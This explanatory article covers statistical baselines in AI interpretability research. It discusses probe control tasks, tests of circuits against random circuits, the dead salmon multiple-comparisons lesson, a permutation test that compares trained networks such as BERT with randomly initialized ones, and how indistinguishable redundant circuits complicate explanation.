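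*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too easy and unlike real language, in which "walk" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table can solve them without learning any parameters. If 5 per cent of the test words are new and the most common category covers 20 per cent of words, a table that guesses that category for every new word will be 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 96 per cent accurate.

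Hewitt and Liang also assumed that only the probe could learn the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by switching to a random model, and the control accuracy dropped substantially. Selectivity therefore depends on the representation as well as on how much the probe can memorize. Researchers still use it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for part-of-speech tagging, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

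### Random circuits and random networks

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly performs a particular task. Researchers usually test one by overwriting the signals on every connection outside it, for example with signals from a different input, and checking whether the network still behaves as before. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared circuits from earlier papers with random circuits drawn from the same trained network. Their null model therefore has randomly chosen connections but learned weights.

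For each proposed circuit, they drew 100 random circuits of a given size and counted how often the proposed one reproduced the network's behaviour better. To conclude at the 5 per cent significance level that it beats at least 90 per cent of random circuits, they needed it to win at least 96 of the 100 comparisons.

The proposed circuits did well on this test. Two of them, both from GPT-2 Small, were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", and the other picks a year that comes after a given year.

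Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests, which required a circuit to perform as well as the whole network, to leave nothing relevant to the task behind when removed, and to contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that other researchers had built into small networks passed all three. Of the four discovered circuits, one passed two tests, another passed one, and the two from GPT-2 Small passed none. About half of the connections in the circuit that handles years could be removed without making it less faithful, so a circuit can be far better than a random one and still be a poor guide to which connections matter.

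Shi and colleagues don't cite the 2018 saliency paper. Their test doesn't answer the question that paper raised, because it doesn't show whether the same search would find a convincing circuit in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) investigated this in toy models small enough to search exhaustively, and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

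A similar result holds for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network is running a proposed algorithm. The researcher looks for a part of the activations that plays the role of each variable in the algorithm, swaps that part between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* credits Sutter and colleagues (2025) with a proof that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find such explanations in random networks. The risk is greatest when the mapping from variables to activations is very flexible, because the mapping, like an oversized probe, can then perform computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

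### The salmon and the test

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 neuroscience study, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested each of the thousands of spots in the scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 false discoveries.

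*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a version of the dead salmon experiment on BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then tested many directions in each layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

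The two results need different explanations. According to the revised paper, a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon. The probe's success may be real, because random BERT, unlike the dead salmon, does take in its input. Like Heap and colleagues' random networks, it retains traces of the review's words. It would still be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned about sentiment.

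An appendix therefore proposes a test that compares the trained network with random networks instead of with chance:

1. Choose a number $T$ that measures how well the explanation works, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Run the whole analysis on the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Make $B$ null models, for example by drawing new random weights $B$ times.
4. Run the whole analysis again on each of them, including the training of any probe.
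5. Count how many null models score at least as high as the trained network, and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the null models' scores. If that is true, $\hat{p}$ is 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the value of $B$.

Suppose a probe is right 78 per cent of the time on a trained network, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A researcher then trains the same kind of probe on 20 random networks. Nineteen of these score between 65 and 75 per cent, and one scores 79 per cent. Then $\hat{p} = (1+1)/21 = 0.095$, which isn't significant at the 5 per cent level, although the original probe beats guessing by 28 points. If that last probe had scored 77 per cent instead, $\hat{p}$ would have been 1/21, or 0.048.

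The researchers ran the test on three probing results, with 100 null models each. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences and BERT's trained weights. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, that means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. The later layers showed a larger advantage over the random networks than the earlier ones. BERT may well represent sentiment in a way this probe doesn't detect, but the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that it does.

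For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than random networks, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with guessing. The paper cautions that the other layers also contain part-of-speech information. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and random layers preserve that identity.

The third result concerned geography. Earlier work had found that a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations, which some take as a sign that the model has learned a map of the world. The researchers repeated part of this work on a small Pythia model, randomizing the layers but keeping the learned embeddings. The probe accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38 per cent after the random layers. The figure stayed slightly higher with the trained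 layers than with the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was about 25 times the typical spread among the random networks. That ratio is large because the random networks differed so little from one another, so it doesn't mean that the layers added much. The trained layers did learn something about geography, but much of the supposed map was already in the embeddings.

The test takes little computing for probes, but it repeats the whole analysis for every null model. Sparse autoencoders like those of Korznikov and colleagues take 12 hours each, so 20 null models would add about 240 hours. The number of null models also limits how small $\hat{p}$ can get. With 100, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Someone who tests all 12 layers of BERT and uses the simplest correction, dividing the 5 per cent threshold by 12, needs a $\hat{p}$ no higher than about 0.0042. No layer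 could pass with fewer than 239 null models, however good its probe. A researcher who wants to avoid the mistake in the salmon example, running many tests without correcting for their number, will therefore often need more than the 20 null models that the paper offers as a workable minimum.

### What to randomize

A network's architecture can be useful even before training. Adebayo and colleagues cited an experiment in which a randomly initialized image network, fitted only to a single damaged picture, could remove noise and fill in missing parts. The untrained sentence encoders are another example. Beating a random network therefore shows that training added something to what the architecture and the input already provide, but failing to beat it doesn't show that the representation contains no information.

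The data also affects how much a random network preserves, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found for images. Sentiment and parts of speech are hard cases because individual words reveal so much about them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that a property a linear probe can't predict from the words would be a useful contrast.

Researchers can also randomize less than the whole network, or something else entirely. The paper lists several options and asks people to report which one they used, because they answer different questions:

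| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score than the null model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture | Training contributed something, in the embeddings or the layers |
| Layers random, embeddings learned | The architecture and the word vectors | The trained layers added something to the word vectors |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | The finding depends on what that block learned |
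| Early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | What the network had learned by then | The finding developed later in training |
| Activations randomly rotated | All the information, spread differently over the neurons | The finding depends on individual neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The trained network | The analysis isn't merely fitting accidental patterns |

The wrong control can make the test meaningless. For example, rotating the activations doesn't change what a linear probe can extract, so the probe's accuracy would stay about the same. The same rotation would be a sensible control for a claim that a particular neuron detects sentiment. In the geography experiment, using fully random networks as the control would have credited the layers with what the embeddings had learned.

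*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of AI must study how models develop during training, and it focuses mainly on early checkpoints. Citing Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps and Heap and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, it notes that both tools produce plausible interpretations of an untrained network. It treats these as two cases of one general problem, which is to tell whether an apparent structure comes from the input data, the model's processing or the researcher's mind.

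They call the comparison with a random network one simple way to use the training process, and they give an example where it is probably not enough. Some neurons in image networks respond to a single class, so they seemed a promising way to understand the network. Later work found that these neurons harm performance, and a further study explained them as a remnant of early training. Comparison with a random network would probably not have exposed the problem, because training did produce these neurons. Researchers had to follow the neurons through training to find out that they were left over from its early stages.

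### Two explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of such false discoveries "a low bar". Its deeper worry is that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, and an appendix shows this with a tiny made-up network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

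$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

A researcher looking for the circuit that computes $Y$ switches units off by setting them to 0. The network still gives the right answer through $A$ when $B$ is off, and through $B$ when $A$ is off. The circuits "$A$ alone", "$B$ alone" and "both" are therefore all perfectly faithful. A comparison with random networks can't distinguish them, because they have the same score and the same $\hat{p}$. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out "both" but leaves a tie between the other two.

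Forcing a unit to take a particular value separates them:

| Situation | Output of the network | Predicted by $A$ alone | Predicted by $B$ alone | Predicted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, $A$ forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, $B$ forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units predicts every row. The preference for small circuits would have thrown out the right answer.

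Large networks often have backup routes like this, and which ones are active may depend on the input, so nobody knows in advance which units to force. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until an experiment can distinguish between them. In the example, the researcher would write that either unit is enough to produce the output, not that the network uses $A$.
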